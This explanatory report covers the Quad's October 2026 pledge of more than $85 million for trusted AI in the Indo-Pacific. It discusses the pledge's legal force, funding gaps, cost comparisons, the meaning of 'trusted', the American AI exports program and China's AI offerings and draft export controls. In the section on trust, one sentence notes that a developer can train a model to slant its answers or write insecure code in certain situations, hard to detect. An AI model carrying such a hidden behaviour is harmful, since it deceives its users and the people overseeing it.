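# The Quad's October 2026 pledge of $85 million for trusted AI in the Indo-Pacific

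## The Quad and how its ministers came to meet in Atlanta

On 31 October 2026 the foreign ministers of the United States, India, Japan and Australia announced in Atlanta that they intended to provide more than $85 million in technical and financial assistance to widen access to trusted AI across the Indo-Pacific. The ministers were US Secretary of State Marco Rubio, S. Jaishankar of India, Toshimitsu Motegi of Japan and Penny Wong of Australia. Their countries form a diplomatic grouping called the Quad. Trusted AI means AI models, chips, cloud services and networks from suppliers that the four governments consider safe to depend on. The Indo-Pacific is the region of the Indian and Pacific Oceans, where aid recipients are mainly in Southeast Asia, South Asia and the Pacific islands. The pledge is part of the *Quad Joint Press Release on Economic Prosperity and Security* (the Atlanta release),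 which also covers chip supply, critical minerals, export restrictions, telecoms networks and shipping.

### A grouping without a treaty

DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, calls the Quad a "diplomatic partnership". CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes it as "semi-formal", and the Lowy Institute's *Towards Meaningful Quad Cooperation on Intelligence* calls it an "informal grouping". The Quad has no founding treaty, secretariat, common budget or staff of its own. Officials from the four member governments do its work alongside their other duties.

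The four governments meet at several levels. Leaders meet at occasional summits, and foreign ministers meet more often. Below them, senior officials known as "sherpas" prepare what the politicians will announce. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Japan-Australia-India-U.S. (Quad) Sherpas' Meeting* (2026), the sherpas met in Delhi on 3 September 2026, about eight weeks before Atlanta. India sent its Foreign Secretary, Vikram Misri, and the United States sent its ambassador to India, Sergio Gor. Specialists hold their own meetings, and senior cyber officials from the four countries met in October. The countries' export credit agencies, the state bodies that lend to or insure exporters, cooperate under a 2024 memorandum.

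The Quad holds no votes and issues a joint text once all four governments can accept its wording. This helps explain some oddities of the Atlanta release. For example, the release does not name China in a passage that most readers took to be about China.

The Quad has no common budget, so each project needs a national agency willing to take it on. Jha (2026), in *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans (Ld)*, a report for the Indian news agency IANS, gave several examples from the release. In Fiji, where the Quad is helping to modernise three ports, the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, supports the planning framework while Australia studies whether a new transshipment port is feasible. The United States alone is providing $10 million for plants that recover minerals from waste. The AI pledge, by contrast, is a single total for the four countries, and Jha noted that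 they had not said how much each would contribute.

### What a joint press release binds anyone to do

Targeted News Service, which redistributes US government releases, lists the Atlanta text as a State Department "Media Note" from the Office of the Spokesman, with a line attributing its release to the four ministers. The English version is the authentic one, and Japan's foreign ministry published a provisional translation beside it.

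Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a written agreement between states that is governed by international law is a binding treaty, whatever its title. In 1978, in a case between Greece and Turkey about the Aegean continental shelf, the International Court of Justice accepted that even a joint communiqué could be a binding agreement. The court examined the wording and circumstances of the communiqué in that case and found no immediate commitment to go to court.

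By that test, the AI pledge almost certainly does not legally oblige the governments to pay. The ministers expressed an intention to provide money, which is wording governments use when they want to avoid binding themselves. No recipient can sue if the money never arrives. Each government still has to find its share through its own budget process.

The release has some practical force, although a government breaks no law by letting an item lapse. It gives officials a list of work their ministers have endorsed and gives the next meeting something to report on, so partners will notice if an item is dropped. For example, the ministers launched frameworks on energy security and critical minerals in New Delhi in May 2026, and in Atlanta they reported on projects under both, including a first Quad Fuel Security Forum in September.

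### From Wilmington to Atlanta

The four countries first worked together on relief after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. Their officials met as a group in 2007, but the meetings then stopped for about a decade. After the four revived the group in 2017, China's foreign minister Wang Yi predicted that it would "dissipate like sea foam". *How the Quad can deliver in a new strategic era*, from the United States Studies Centre, recalls his remark as one of many obituaries for the group. Leaders' summits began in 2021, under President Joe Biden. The fourth took place in Wilmington, Delaware, on 21 September 2024, and the fact sheet from India's Prime Minister's Office (2024) covers subjects ranging from pandemics and disaster response to maritime security.

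Then the summits stopped for more than two years. The foreign ministers met in Washington in January 2025, and in Australia's Foreign Minister's *Joint Statement by the Quad Foreign Ministers* they committed themselves to stronger maritime, economic and technology security. In July 2025 they went further and sorted the Quad's work under four headings, in a statement that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs keeps on its website:

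- maritime and transnational security
- economic prosperity and security
- critical and emerging technology
- humanitarian assistance and emergency response

The Atlanta release takes its title from the second heading, though its contents come from all four. The July 2025 meeting also launched the Quad Critical Minerals Initiative. The ministers added a framework for carrying it out in May 2026, and some press accounts wrongly date the initiative itself to that month.

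India was to host the next leaders' summit in late 2025. President Donald Trump cancelled his visit because of trade and tariff disputes with New Delhi (Shalal, 2026, *Rubio hosts meeting of Indo-Pacific Quad, wraps up G20 gathering*, Reuters). In November 2025 an unnamed Australian analyst, quoted by the United States Studies Centre, judged the Quad "either dead or on life support".

The foreign ministers met for the eleventh time on 26 May 2026, in New Delhi. The Stimson Center's *Takeaways from the Quad Foreign Ministers Meeting* (2026) described the meeting as taking place "amid looming questions" about whether the grouping would continue. Rubio told reporters that the four wanted a "forum of action", according to The Star's *Quad foreign ministers fight for relevance in New Delhi* (2026). The meeting lasted about an hour and produced a joint statement, a fact sheet, the minerals framework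 and a statement on energy security. The new projects included the port work in Fiji and a scheme for sharing maritime surveillance.

In *Five Takeaways from the Quad Joint Statement*, ORF America saw a narrower agenda in those papers than in earlier years, with economic security first and technology less prominent. It attributed the change to Pax Silica, a US-led coalition to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and computing. All four Quad countries belong to the coalition, and ORF America thought it appeared to have absorbed work they might otherwise have done as the Quad. The Atlanta release only partly fits that reading. The ministers praised Pax Silica by name, but they also pledged their largest sum to AI and named a Quad scheme, the Quad SI Accelerator, as one channel for the money.

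The ministers met again on 22 July 2026 in Manila, alongside the annual meetings of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). In the *Joint Press Release on Cooperation with ASEAN by the Quad Foreign Ministers* (Australia's Foreign Minister, 2026), they pledged "unwavering support for ASEAN unity and centrality", meaning ASEAN's place at the centre of the region's diplomacy. Jiji Press reported in *Quad Foreign Ministers Agree to Deepen Cooperation with ASEAN* (2026) that the ministers also hoped to build momentum for an early leaders' summit.

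### Forty minutes beside the G20

Atlanta was the third ministers' meeting of the year and the shortest. It began shortly after nine in the morning and lasted about 40 minutes, according to *日米豪印外相、アトランタで今年3回目の会合 AI支援に8500万ドル超の意向* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 based on the foreign ministry's notices. The New Delhi and Manila meetings had taken about an hour each, so the ministers spent about two hours and 40 minutes together as the Quad in 2026 before the leaders met. They could not have drafted a text with more than a dozen separate projects in 40 minutes, so the sherpas and the specialist groups must have done nearly all of it beforehand.

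The Quad ministers were in Atlanta for a two-day meeting of foreign ministers from the G20, the group of major economies that includes China and Russia. Rubio hosted the Quad and soon afterwards chaired the G20's closing session. The timing suited a text about supply chains. Shalal (2026), in *Indo-Pacific Quad ministers work on supply chains, denounce arbitrary export restrictions*, reported that Japan had sharply criticized Beijing's limits on mineral exports and that Washington was gathering G20 countries worried about China's hold on rare earths. According to his ministry's account, reported by IANS in *Quad ministers tout progress on supply chains, critical minerals in Atlanta* (2026), Motegi called the meeting a chance to show "the outcomes of practical cooperation", above all in economics.

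The ministers discussed more than their joint release covered. According to Japan's foreign ministry, they talked about the East and South China Seas and the Middle East, and Motegi raised North Korea's nuclear weapons and its abductions of Japanese citizens. He also said he strongly opposed changing the status quo by force or coercion. IANS, in *Quad discusses sea tensions, economic coercion* (2026), noted that the Japanese ministry attributed this position to Motegi himself and that neither its account nor the joint release named China. The ministers spoke jointly on "economic coercion", the use of trade or investment to force another government to change its policy.

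The ministers closed by looking forward to a leaders' summit. Jacob noted in *Quad sharpens economic, maritime strategy amid growing concerns over China's influence* (2026) that they gave no timeline, although Reuters was already reporting plans for a summit in Manila in mid-November. The leaders met there on 17 November (Prime Minister of Australia, *Quad Leaders' Summit Joint Press Release*, 2026).

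### Why the text has "Super Intelligence" where others write AI

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order telling US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, for artificial intelligence of every kind. The order did not change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Readers will misunderstand the Atlanta release if they give the term its usual research meaning of a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything.

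Agencies quickly adopted the term. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) concerns exports of advanced American semiconductors worth tens of billions of dollars. A few months earlier, officials would have called this kind of transaction an AI deal.

The other three governments did not adopt the American term "Super Intelligence (SI)". The English text of the Atlanta release uses it, with a footnote defining the term as artificial intelligence in Australia, India and Japan. Japan's translators put "AI" first and added the American term in brackets, including in the name of the Quad SI Accelerator. The difference is only in vocabulary, and the pledge covers ordinary AI.

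### The commitments

Some of the release covers finished work. Jha reported that the four countries have so far awarded over 2,000 fellowships in infrastructure in South Asia, Southeast Asia and the Pacific. IANS reported in *India anchors Quad maritime security push* (2026) that an Indian Coast Guard vessel carried observers from all four countries from Chennai to Perth between 25 September and 7 October. The table lists the main plans, as reported by Jha, IANS and 日本時事新聞. In the table, a chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that losing one would stop production further along. Open RAN is mobile network equipment built to open standards, so that an operator can combine parts from different makers.

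| Subject | What the four governments plan | Sum or date reported |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted AI | Technical and financial assistance, partly through the Quad SI Accelerator | More than $85 million |
| Chips and AI hardware | A new effort to find chokepoints before they cause disruption | None |
| Telecoms | Choose priority countries for work on 5G, 6G and Open RAN; prepare a pipeline of trusted 5G projects | None |
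| Critical minerals | Recover minerals from discarded electronics and scrap | $10 million from the US, for India and ASEAN countries |
| Business and finance | A first Quad Business Leaders' Forum; a meeting of export credit agencies in Tokyo | Agencies: 18 November 2026 |
| Ports and cables | Modernise three ports in Fiji; advance trusted undersea cable routes | None |
| Maritime security | A first joint surveillance exercise; a symposium with regional partners | 2027 |
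| Online scams | Dismantle scam operations and hold their leaders accountable | None |
| Disaster relief | Australia, Japan and the US to send observers to India's annual exercise | November 2026 |

Most of the dates are for meetings and exercises, which officials can arrange without new money. The four countries used their firmest language for one of their vaguest plans. They "committed to dismantling" scam operations, but IANS found no specific enforcement action or timetable behind the promise. Only the AI and minerals plans come with a sum. The ministers named the country that will pay the minerals money but did not do so for the AI money, which is more than eight times as much.

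## The pledge of more than $85 million for trusted AI

The ministers dealt with the AI money briefly, expressing an "intention to provide" more than $85 million. The aid is to be both technical and financial, and the Quad SI Accelerator is only one of its channels. The ministers used a firmer word, "commitment", for American funding of mineral recovery, as Jha reported.

### From intention to headline

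Editors made the intention sound more definite. Jiji Press headlined its report *Japan, 3 Others Pledge 85 M. Dlrs for Indo-Pacific AI Access* (2026), although its first sentence describes only "a plan to provide" the money. Deccan Chronicle ran the Press Trust of India's story as *Quad Pledges $85 Million for AI Access, Boosts Critical Minerals Cooperation* (2026). Both headlines dropped the words "more than". The Spanish agency EFE reported the intention correctly, but Paraguay's ABC Color ran its story as *EE.UU., Australia, India y Japón acuerdan invertir en desarrollo de IA* (2026), meaning "US, Australia, India and Japan agree to invest in AI development". At the leaders' summit seventeen days after Atlanta, President Trump cited a funding commitment of more than $85 million, according to EconoTimes' *Quad Leaders Back AI Accelerator* (2026).

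"Pledge" is fair shorthand for a public promise by four ministers. "Invest" is misleading because the ministers offered assistance, while an investor expects a return. "Commitment" is stronger than the Atlanta wording.

Officials may have reached "more than $85 million" by adding up several programmes and rounding down. Politicians who choose a target tend to pick a figure like $50 million or $100 million. If that guess is right, the four governments already have a breakdown and chose not to publish it.

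The phrase "technical and financial assistance" also leaves the real cost unclear. Technical assistance usually means experts, training, legal advice and studies of possible projects. Financial assistance can mean grants, loans, guarantees or shares in a company. A government that lends $10 million expects repayment, so the loan should cost it less than a grant of the same size. When a donor makes a soft loan to another government, OECD rules count as aid only what the borrower saves compared with a standard loan. The ministers did not explain how they calculated their total. It could mean $85 million of spending, or a good deal less if it includes loans at face value or donated software at list price.

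### How the Quad SI Accelerator would work

The Quad's Accelerator is "intended to coordinate and fund" work on access to trusted AI, its deployment, and technical assistance, according to the leaders' text of 17 November. That text, on the website of the Prime Minister of Australia, is the fullest official description of the scheme. The scheme is distinct from the AI processors that the chip industry calls accelerators, and from the funding and mentoring programmes of the same name for start-ups.

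The ministers named the Accelerator as one channel for the $85 million in assistance but, as EconoTimes noted, set no separate budget for it. Under their wording, most of the money could go through the Accelerator, or only a small part of it.

The Quad has no common budget, so it is not obvious how it can fund a scheme. The four governments could pay into one account, managed by one of them or a development bank under common rules. Alternatively, each could fund and run its own programme under the Quad's name.

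Past practice suggests that the Quad countries will run separate programmes. When the leaders announced a partnership on undersea cables in 2023, Australia set up its own cable programme, and the United States contributed through a separate $5 million scheme for technical help and training, according to the White House's *Quad Leaders’ Summit Fact Sheet* (2023). The energy security initiative of May 2026 has a similar design. Each country would draw on the resources of its own energy sector, according to the governments' fact sheet, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published.

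Separate programmes are quicker to start because officials do not have to negotiate a fund first, but they make more work for recipients. A ministry in Laos or Fiji might have to deal with four agencies, each with its own application form and reporting rules, unless the Accelerator gives it a single place to apply. Neither the ministers nor the leaders named an office, a director or a way to apply.

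### What the ministers left open

On the day of the announcement, EconoTimes' *Quad Plans to Map Chip and AI Hardware Supply Risks* (2026) noted that the ministers had given no funding source, allocation by country, project list or delivery schedule. The gaps matter in different ways:

- **Each country's share.** An even split would come to about $21 million each. The US economy is larger than the other three combined, so an uneven split is more likely, but the ministers did not describe one.
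- **Whether the money is new.** A government can put a new label on a training programme that it had already funded. Recipients would then gain nothing from the announcement.
- **Recipients.** The ministers spoke of the Indo-Pacific as a whole. They did not even rule out spending in India, which is both a donor of the AI money and a recipient of the minerals money.
- **Projects and schedule.** The same total means $85 million a year if the governments spend it in one year and $17 million a year if they take five.
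- **Who decides that a supplier is trusted.** The ministers named no authority, list or standard.

Budget papers could fill most of these gaps, but by early December 2026 no budget line or agency statement tying money to the pledge had appeared. The leaders' text of 17 November does not give a sum for the Accelerator or name an agency to run it.

More evidence could appear within months. Japan's cabinet normally approves a draft budget in late December. India's finance minister usually presents the national budget on 1 February, and Australia's government usually presents its own in May, with a separate summary of foreign aid. The US State Department generally has to notify Congress before it commits foreign aid money. It absorbed what was left of the US Agency for International Development in July 2025, so it would most likely manage any American share. Any of these governments could also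 confirm funding by publishing a call for applications or a first contract.

### What a poorer country needs before it can use AI

Suppose the health ministry of Laos wants a tool that answers nurses' questions in Lao. It can rent a model over the internet from a foreign company, or run an open-weight model, which anyone may download, on rented servers. Either way, it does not have to build a data centre. Clinics still need electricity and an internet connection. The model has to handle Lao medical vocabulary, and someone has to digitise the national treatment guidelines. The ministry also needs staff who can check the answers before nurses rely on them, and an official with the authority to buy the service and the budget to keep paying for it.

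A grant can help with some of these needs much more than others.

| Requirement | What a poorer country often lacks | What a grant of a few million dollars can do |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chips and data centres, or the foreign currency to rent them | Rent computing for some universities and ministries |
| Electricity | A steady supply; most people in Papua New Guinea have no grid connection at all | Pay for studies and for back-up power at a few sites |
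| Connectivity | Affordable mobile data and, on islands, a second cable | Pay for planning and advice, but rarely for the cable |
| Models in local languages | Enough text and speech in languages such as Lao, Khmer or Tok Pisin | Collect recordings, pay translators, adapt an open-weight model and test it |
| Data | Digital records and rules for sharing them | Digitise records and help to draft privacy rules |
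| Trained staff | Engineers, and officials who can judge a seller's claims | Train thousands of people, some of whom will leave for better pay |
| Buyers in government | Procurement rules for AI and a yearly budget for it | Supply advisers and model contracts, but not pay the bill for ever |

Language work may be the best match for a sum of this size. AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text, and a sentence in Burmese or Khmer often breaks into more tokens than the same sentence in English. Speakers of those languages can therefore pay more for a service that works less well in their language. In December 2023, Singapore's government set aside S$70 million, then about US$52 million, for a programme to build language models for Southeast Asia. The Quad total is about one and a half times that, although the Singapore programme also drew on expertise and computing facilities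 that most of its neighbours do not have.

Power and connectivity, which countries need for many reasons besides AI, are harder to improve with grants because they cost far more than the four governments have offered. Unless the donors combine the AI assistance with other projects, it will reach only people who already have electricity and a usable connection. They could, for example, link it to the Quad countries' mapping of digital identity standards, which Jha reported. That work could help a ministry connect an AI service to its records.

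### How far $85 million goes

ASEAN's eleven members, including Timor-Leste, which joined in 2025, have about 700 million people. Spread across that population, $85 million is a one-time payment of about 12 cents a person. If the money also had to cover Bangladesh, Nepal, Sri Lanka and the Pacific islands, the figure would fall to about nine cents.

The $85 million would buy about 354,000 paid chatbot accounts for one year, at $20 a month each. That would cover fewer than one in ten of Indonesia's more than four million civil servants.

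Buying chips would use up the money even faster. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, does not publish list prices for its top products, and the price depends on the model and order size. The table uses a range of assumed prices and assumes that all the money is spent on chips.

| Assumed price of one chip | Chips for $85 million |
|---|---|
| $30,000 | about 2,830 |
| $40,000 | about 2,130 |
| $50,000 | 1,700 |

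A buyer also needs servers, networking, cooling and a building, so a working installation might hold 1,000 to 1,500 chips and would need two or three megawatts of power. A national research centre could use it to run open-weight models for universities and government offices, and to adapt them to local languages. The centre could not train a model to compete with those of the leading companies, which use clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. The chips would also need replacing after several years.

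The pledge would provide much more per person if the governments chose a smaller area. The independent Pacific island states other than Papua New Guinea together have fewer than three million people. For them, $85 million would come to about $30 a person, enough to make a visible difference to schools, clinics and ministries.

### Can a small sum draw in larger ones?

Supporters of small aid programmes would object that the $85 million can pay for a step that is holding up a larger project, and that nobody expects it to pay for a region's computers. A bank will not lend $200 million for a data centre until somebody has studied the power supply, the site and the likely customers. Such a study may cost $1 million or $2 million, which a poor government may not want to risk on a project that might never go ahead. Australia's port study in Fiji is early work of this sort.

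Training can also have a large effect relative to its cost. At an assumed $5,000 a person, $20 million would train 4,000 officials. If a few dozen of them later wrote their countries' rules for buying AI, they would influence how those governments spent their own technology budgets for years. The donors could also bring in public lenders such as export credit agencies, which can lend far more than aid agencies can give. The four governments have been this ambitious before, in their minerals framework of May 2026, which describes up to $20 billion in public and private backing, according to EconoTimes.

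The argument is sound, but it depends on other people's decisions. To bring in $1 billion, each dollar of the pledge would have to attract nearly $12 from elsewhere. In low-income countries, development banks have typically attracted less than one dollar of private money per dollar of their own. A feasibility study can attract much more per dollar when construction follows, but many studies lead to no construction.

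It is also hard to know which investments would have happened without the pledge. In 2024 Microsoft announced plans to invest $1.7 billion in Indonesia and $2.2 billion in Malaysia. If the Quad paid for a data-centre study near Kuala Lumpur, it might claim credit for investment that was already planned. A grant would make more difference in Laos or Solomon Islands, but private lenders are less likely to follow it there because fewer customers can pay.

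The donors could also spread the money too thinly. If they divided $85 million equally among 20 countries over three years, each country would receive about $1.4 million a year before administrative costs. That would pay for a small team of advisers and some courses.

On balance, a small sum is much better suited to training, language data and procurement advice in a few countries than to building AI infrastructure across the region, because the results of these smaller projects do not depend on a later investor. Until the governments publish a list of projects, it will be unclear which use they intend.

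### What "trusted" means

A government choosing an AI service can ask about the supplier or about the model. Questions about the supplier include who controls the company, which government can give it orders, and how well it protects its systems and its customers' data. Questions about the model include whether it answers accurately in the user's language, refuses dangerous requests, and keeps working as expected when people use it in ways its developers did not foresee.

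The two sets of questions can have opposite answers. An American service with excellent security might give a nurse in Laos the wrong dose, while a Chinese open-weight model might give the right one. The Chinese model would send no patient data to China if the ministry ran it on isolated servers in Singapore, but a strict ownership test would still exclude it. The exclusion would have some basis, because a developer can train a model to slant its answers or write insecure code in certain situations, and inspectors cannot yet reliably rule this out.

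Many of the tests that governments apply to suppliers come from rules on telecoms equipment. In 2018 Australia barred vendors from its 5G networks if a foreign government was likely to give them orders that conflicted with Australian law. Since 2021 India has required telecoms operators to buy new equipment from sources that a national authority has approved as trusted. Both governments look first at the company and the state behind it.

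The ministers in Atlanta did not define "trusted", but their use of the word fits checking an AI system's supplier much better than testing the model itself. Jha reported that they also wanted trusted 5G projects, trusted undersea cable routes, and secure and trusted supplies of advanced chips and AI hardware. For networks and hardware, the word must refer mainly to who makes and controls the equipment and how secure it is. In an earlier fact sheet from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Quad likewise promised "secure and trusted" communications infrastructure.

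The San Francisco Declaration, signed two weeks after Atlanta, supports the same conclusion. All four Quad countries and six others signed it on 15 November at a meeting of Pax Silica. According to The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026), the signatories agreed on a common framework for identifying the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure behind AI supply chains, and promised to work together to protect them. Their concern was protecting AI's suppliers and equipment, a separate task from checking what a model does.

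The ministers more likely meant AI from trusted suppliers, and left the quality of the models to others. The long account of the release in 日本時事新聞 mentions no project to test models, and it places the AI money beside the ministers' praise for Pax Silica. Some evidence does support a broader reading. Jiji Press wrote of "reliable" AI services in English, and the Japanese phrase that 日本時事新聞 used, 信頼できる, can mean either reliable or trustworthy, so a Japanese reader could reasonably expect AI that works well.

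A health ministry that took "trusted" as a certificate of quality might skip the tests its patients need most. The donors could avoid this by using part of the technical assistance to test models in local languages and for local uses, which would cost little compared with computing power.

It is also unclear who would approve a supplier. The four governments have not published a common list for AI, and their restrictions have not always matched. In early 2025 Australia banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from government devices. At about the same time, India's finance ministry told its staff to keep AI tools off office computers, naming both DeepSeek and the American ChatGPT as examples. If each country runs its own programme under the Accelerator's name, the agency that pays will probably decide case by case, through the conditions in its contracts. An American agency might then favour the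 suppliers that Washington already promotes through its AI export scheme.

Recipients can also ask which country's laws apply to their data. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can use a court order to obtain data that US companies store abroad. A government in Southeast Asia might accept that risk more readily than the risk of Chinese access, or it might want to avoid both by running an open-weight model on its own servers.

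After the Atlanta meeting, Jaishankar wrote on X that the Quad's continuing commitments included "ensuring freedom of choice" in the Indo-Pacific, as Prokerala's *EAM Jaishankar urges Quad to focus on freedom of choice* (2026) reported. The AI assistance would widen that choice for a country whose only affordable offer comes from a Chinese company, but would narrow it if the donors required recipients to give up Chinese models. The ministers did not say whether they would set such a condition.

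## What the United States and China offer other countries in AI

A health ministry in Laos or Fiji can get its computing power, AI model and application from different countries. It could run a Chinese model on an American company's servers in Singapore and pay a local firm to write the software that nurses use. Small Pacific states have less choice, because the nearest large data centres are mostly in Australia and New Zealand, and every service depends on a cable or satellite link.

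The US government competes for these customers by grouping American companies' products into ready-made packages and helping foreign buyers borrow. Chinese companies compete by giving away many of their models and selling the computing power to run them. In much of the region, the Quad's AI assistance would reach people who already use both American and Chinese AI.

### How the American AI Exports Program works

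President Trump ordered what is now called the American SI Exports Program in July 2025, and the US Department of Commerce runs it. Officials have used that name since the September 2026 order on vocabulary. Companies apply in groups called consortia. Under the call for proposals in the Federal Register (2026), each consortium must offer a "full-stack" package with five layers. The last column of the table applies these layers to the Lao nurses' tool.

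| Layer | What it contains | For a Lao health ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and infrastructure | Chips, servers, storage, networks, cloud services | Rented computing, perhaps in Singapore |
| Data | Tools to collect, clean and label data | Digitised treatment guidelines |
| Models | The AI models themselves | A model that answers in Lao |
| Security | Protection for models, data and systems | Safeguards for patient records |
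| Applications | Software for a particular job | The screen that nurses use |

A sale would go through these steps:

1. An American company applies on behalf of its consortium. It does not need to have a buyer yet, but it must name at least one target country or region.
2. The department checks that the application is complete, then aims to decide within 60 days, in consultation with other agencies. It uses no fixed scoring formula and sets no limit on the number of packages.
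3. American officials show the selected packages to foreign governments and companies as a "menu".
4. The buyer negotiates with the consortium. It can take only some of the layers.
5. If the deal needs an export licence or public finance, US agencies can give it priority. They do not guarantee either.

Under the program's ownership rules, no consortium may include a Chinese company as a member, subcontractor or local partner. American owners must normally hold at least 51% of the company behind the model. Under an exception for open-weight models, a French model could qualify if an American company deployed and supported it, but a Chinese model could not, even on American servers. The ministry could still arrange to run a Chinese model on American servers outside the program.

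These rules apply only to the American program, but an American agency spending part of the Quad's $85 million might use them to decide which suppliers are "trusted".

In exceptional cases, the department may accept a foreign "national champion" as the supplier of the model or the main supplier of hardware, but only for that company's home market. An Indonesian company could supply the model for a package sold in Indonesia, but not for one sold in Malaysia.

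### Where the program stood in late 2026

Consortia submitted 78 applications by the June deadline, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported that this was three times the department's internal estimate and that officials worried they had too few staff to carry out the work.

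The department named the first 33 packages on 16 November, the day before the Quad leaders met. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes the package from Salesforce, a business software company. It offers Salesforce's cloud platform with data management software and AI agents that can run on Salesforce's models or other companies'. The department selects packages before any sale, so the list does not show that a foreign government has bought anything.

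A second phase, which was due to open to applicants on 30 November, may suit small countries better. Companies can apply with a single deal in mind and have to cover only the layers that deal needs, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*. A ministry in Fiji, for example, might want one AI application and have little use for a choice of complete systems.

### What public finance would mean for a buyer

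Most of the public money would come as credit, mainly from the US Export-Import Bank, which helps foreign customers buy American goods and services. The bank could insure the seller or guarantee repayment for a cloud contract or cybersecurity tools, according to Nextgov's *Export-Import Bank set to consider framework backing US AI exports* (2026). It could lend directly for a data centre.

Suppose a government borrows $50 million from a commercial bank to buy servers, and EXIM promises to repay the bank if the government defaults. The government still owes the full $50 million, but because the bank takes less risk, it might charge two percentage points less interest, which would save the government about $1 million in the first year.

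EXIM has also relaxed its rules on foreign parts for AI exports that the Commerce Department has approved. It estimates that the change would add more than $80 million in support, an increase of about a third, apparently for a single example deal. If so, the extra credit for one large project would nearly equal the Quad's entire $85 million pledge.

Estimates of the money available differ because they count different things. The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* put EXIM's unused lending capacity at more than $100 billion, but the bank supports exports of every kind and lends only when it reasonably expects repayment. *America's AI Exports Program*, by the Washington think tank IFP, called the program's financial resources "modest" and far too small to support American companies everywhere.

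Laos would be a difficult borrower because it already struggles to repay its foreign debts. Grants from the Quad could therefore matter most in countries where EXIM is least likely to lend. The United States has announced some help of that kind on its own. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, it promised Peace Corps technical volunteers and a new World Bank fund to help countries adopt AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

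Critics doubt that the American AI Exports Program will change many decisions. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) noted that AI companies' existing sales channels seem to work well, so Washington might take credit for deals that would have happened anyway. Winter-Levy and Tawil's *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) urged the administration to use the program as a tool of economic statecraft instead. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had already recommended concentrating scarce money on "swing markets", strategically important countries where private companies may invest too little.

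The department partly followed that advice. It will generally favour markets where American help could decide whether a country chooses US or Chinese technology. But it lets each consortium choose its own markets, and companies have good commercial reasons to start with rich customers. Indonesia is a plausible target because it is large, but Vanuatu would need outside funding to become one.

### What Chinese companies offer

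The Chinese company DeepSeek has published the complete weights of its V4-Pro model, which are the numbers that determine how the model responds. The licence lets anyone use, change and resell the model. An Indonesian university, for example, can download V4-Pro without permission from DeepSeek or the Chinese government, and DeepSeek cannot later switch off the university's copy.

V4-Pro is free to download but costs money to run. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine 南风窗. At one byte each, the parameters fill 1.6 terabytes of memory. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes, so the university would need two servers, with 16 chips in total. At the $40,000 a chip assumed earlier, the chips alone would cost $640,000. Most ministries would do better to rent computing power or choose a smaller model.

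Alper and Nellis of Reuters reported in May 2026 that DeepSeek had released a free model tailored to chips from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. A buyer that cannot get American chips could therefore run a Chinese model on Chinese chips, if Huawei has enough to export.

Chinese companies also rent out computing power in the region. Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei have data centres in Southeast Asia, and Alibaba opened its third in Malaysia in July 2025. Huawei also benefits from having supplied many of the region's mobile networks, because telecoms operators already know its engineers and prices.

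Technology companies use training to help sell their products. Huawei has run a programme for students called Seeds for the Future since 2008, beginning in Thailand. It teaches general skills and how to use Huawei's products, just as Microsoft and Amazon teach their trainees to use Microsoft and Amazon products. In a September 2024 plan, the Chinese government also promised developing countries ten AI workshops and seminars by the end of 2025.

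### Beijing's proposals for cooperation

China has also sought a leading role in setting international rules on AI. President Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In July 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, sponsored by more than 140 countries, on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai.

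These proposals appeal to governments that have little say in how AI develops. At the summit in India, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios set out the opposite US position. He rejected global governance of AI and urged countries to seek "real AI sovereignty", which he defined as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". In his view, countries could have strategic autonomy without making everything themselves, and build on American technology while keeping sensitive data at home.

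A country can take the help without accepting either view. It can vote for China's resolution at the United Nations and buy computing from Microsoft.

### China's draft controls of 16 October 2026

Two weeks before the Atlanta meeting, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. The draft would ban exports of 14 and require companies to obtain a licence to export the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

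A large model would fall under the restrictions if it met any one of three tests, as 荣 explained:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world

China's draft rules would ban exports of core technology from AI models trained on the country's most sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for uses such as national defence, according to Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. The draft also covers some chip designs and the fast connections inside large computing clusters.

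The exemptions matter more to most foreign users. The Chinese commerce ministry would not restrict any use of a model through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets one program use another). It would also exempt technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The table applies these rules to choices that an Indonesian ministry might make.

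| What the ministry wants | Likely treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Use a Chinese model through an app or API | No export control |
| Download V4-Pro, whose weights are already public | No export control |
| Rent computing from a Chinese company's own data centre in Jakarta | Simplified licence for the Chinese company |
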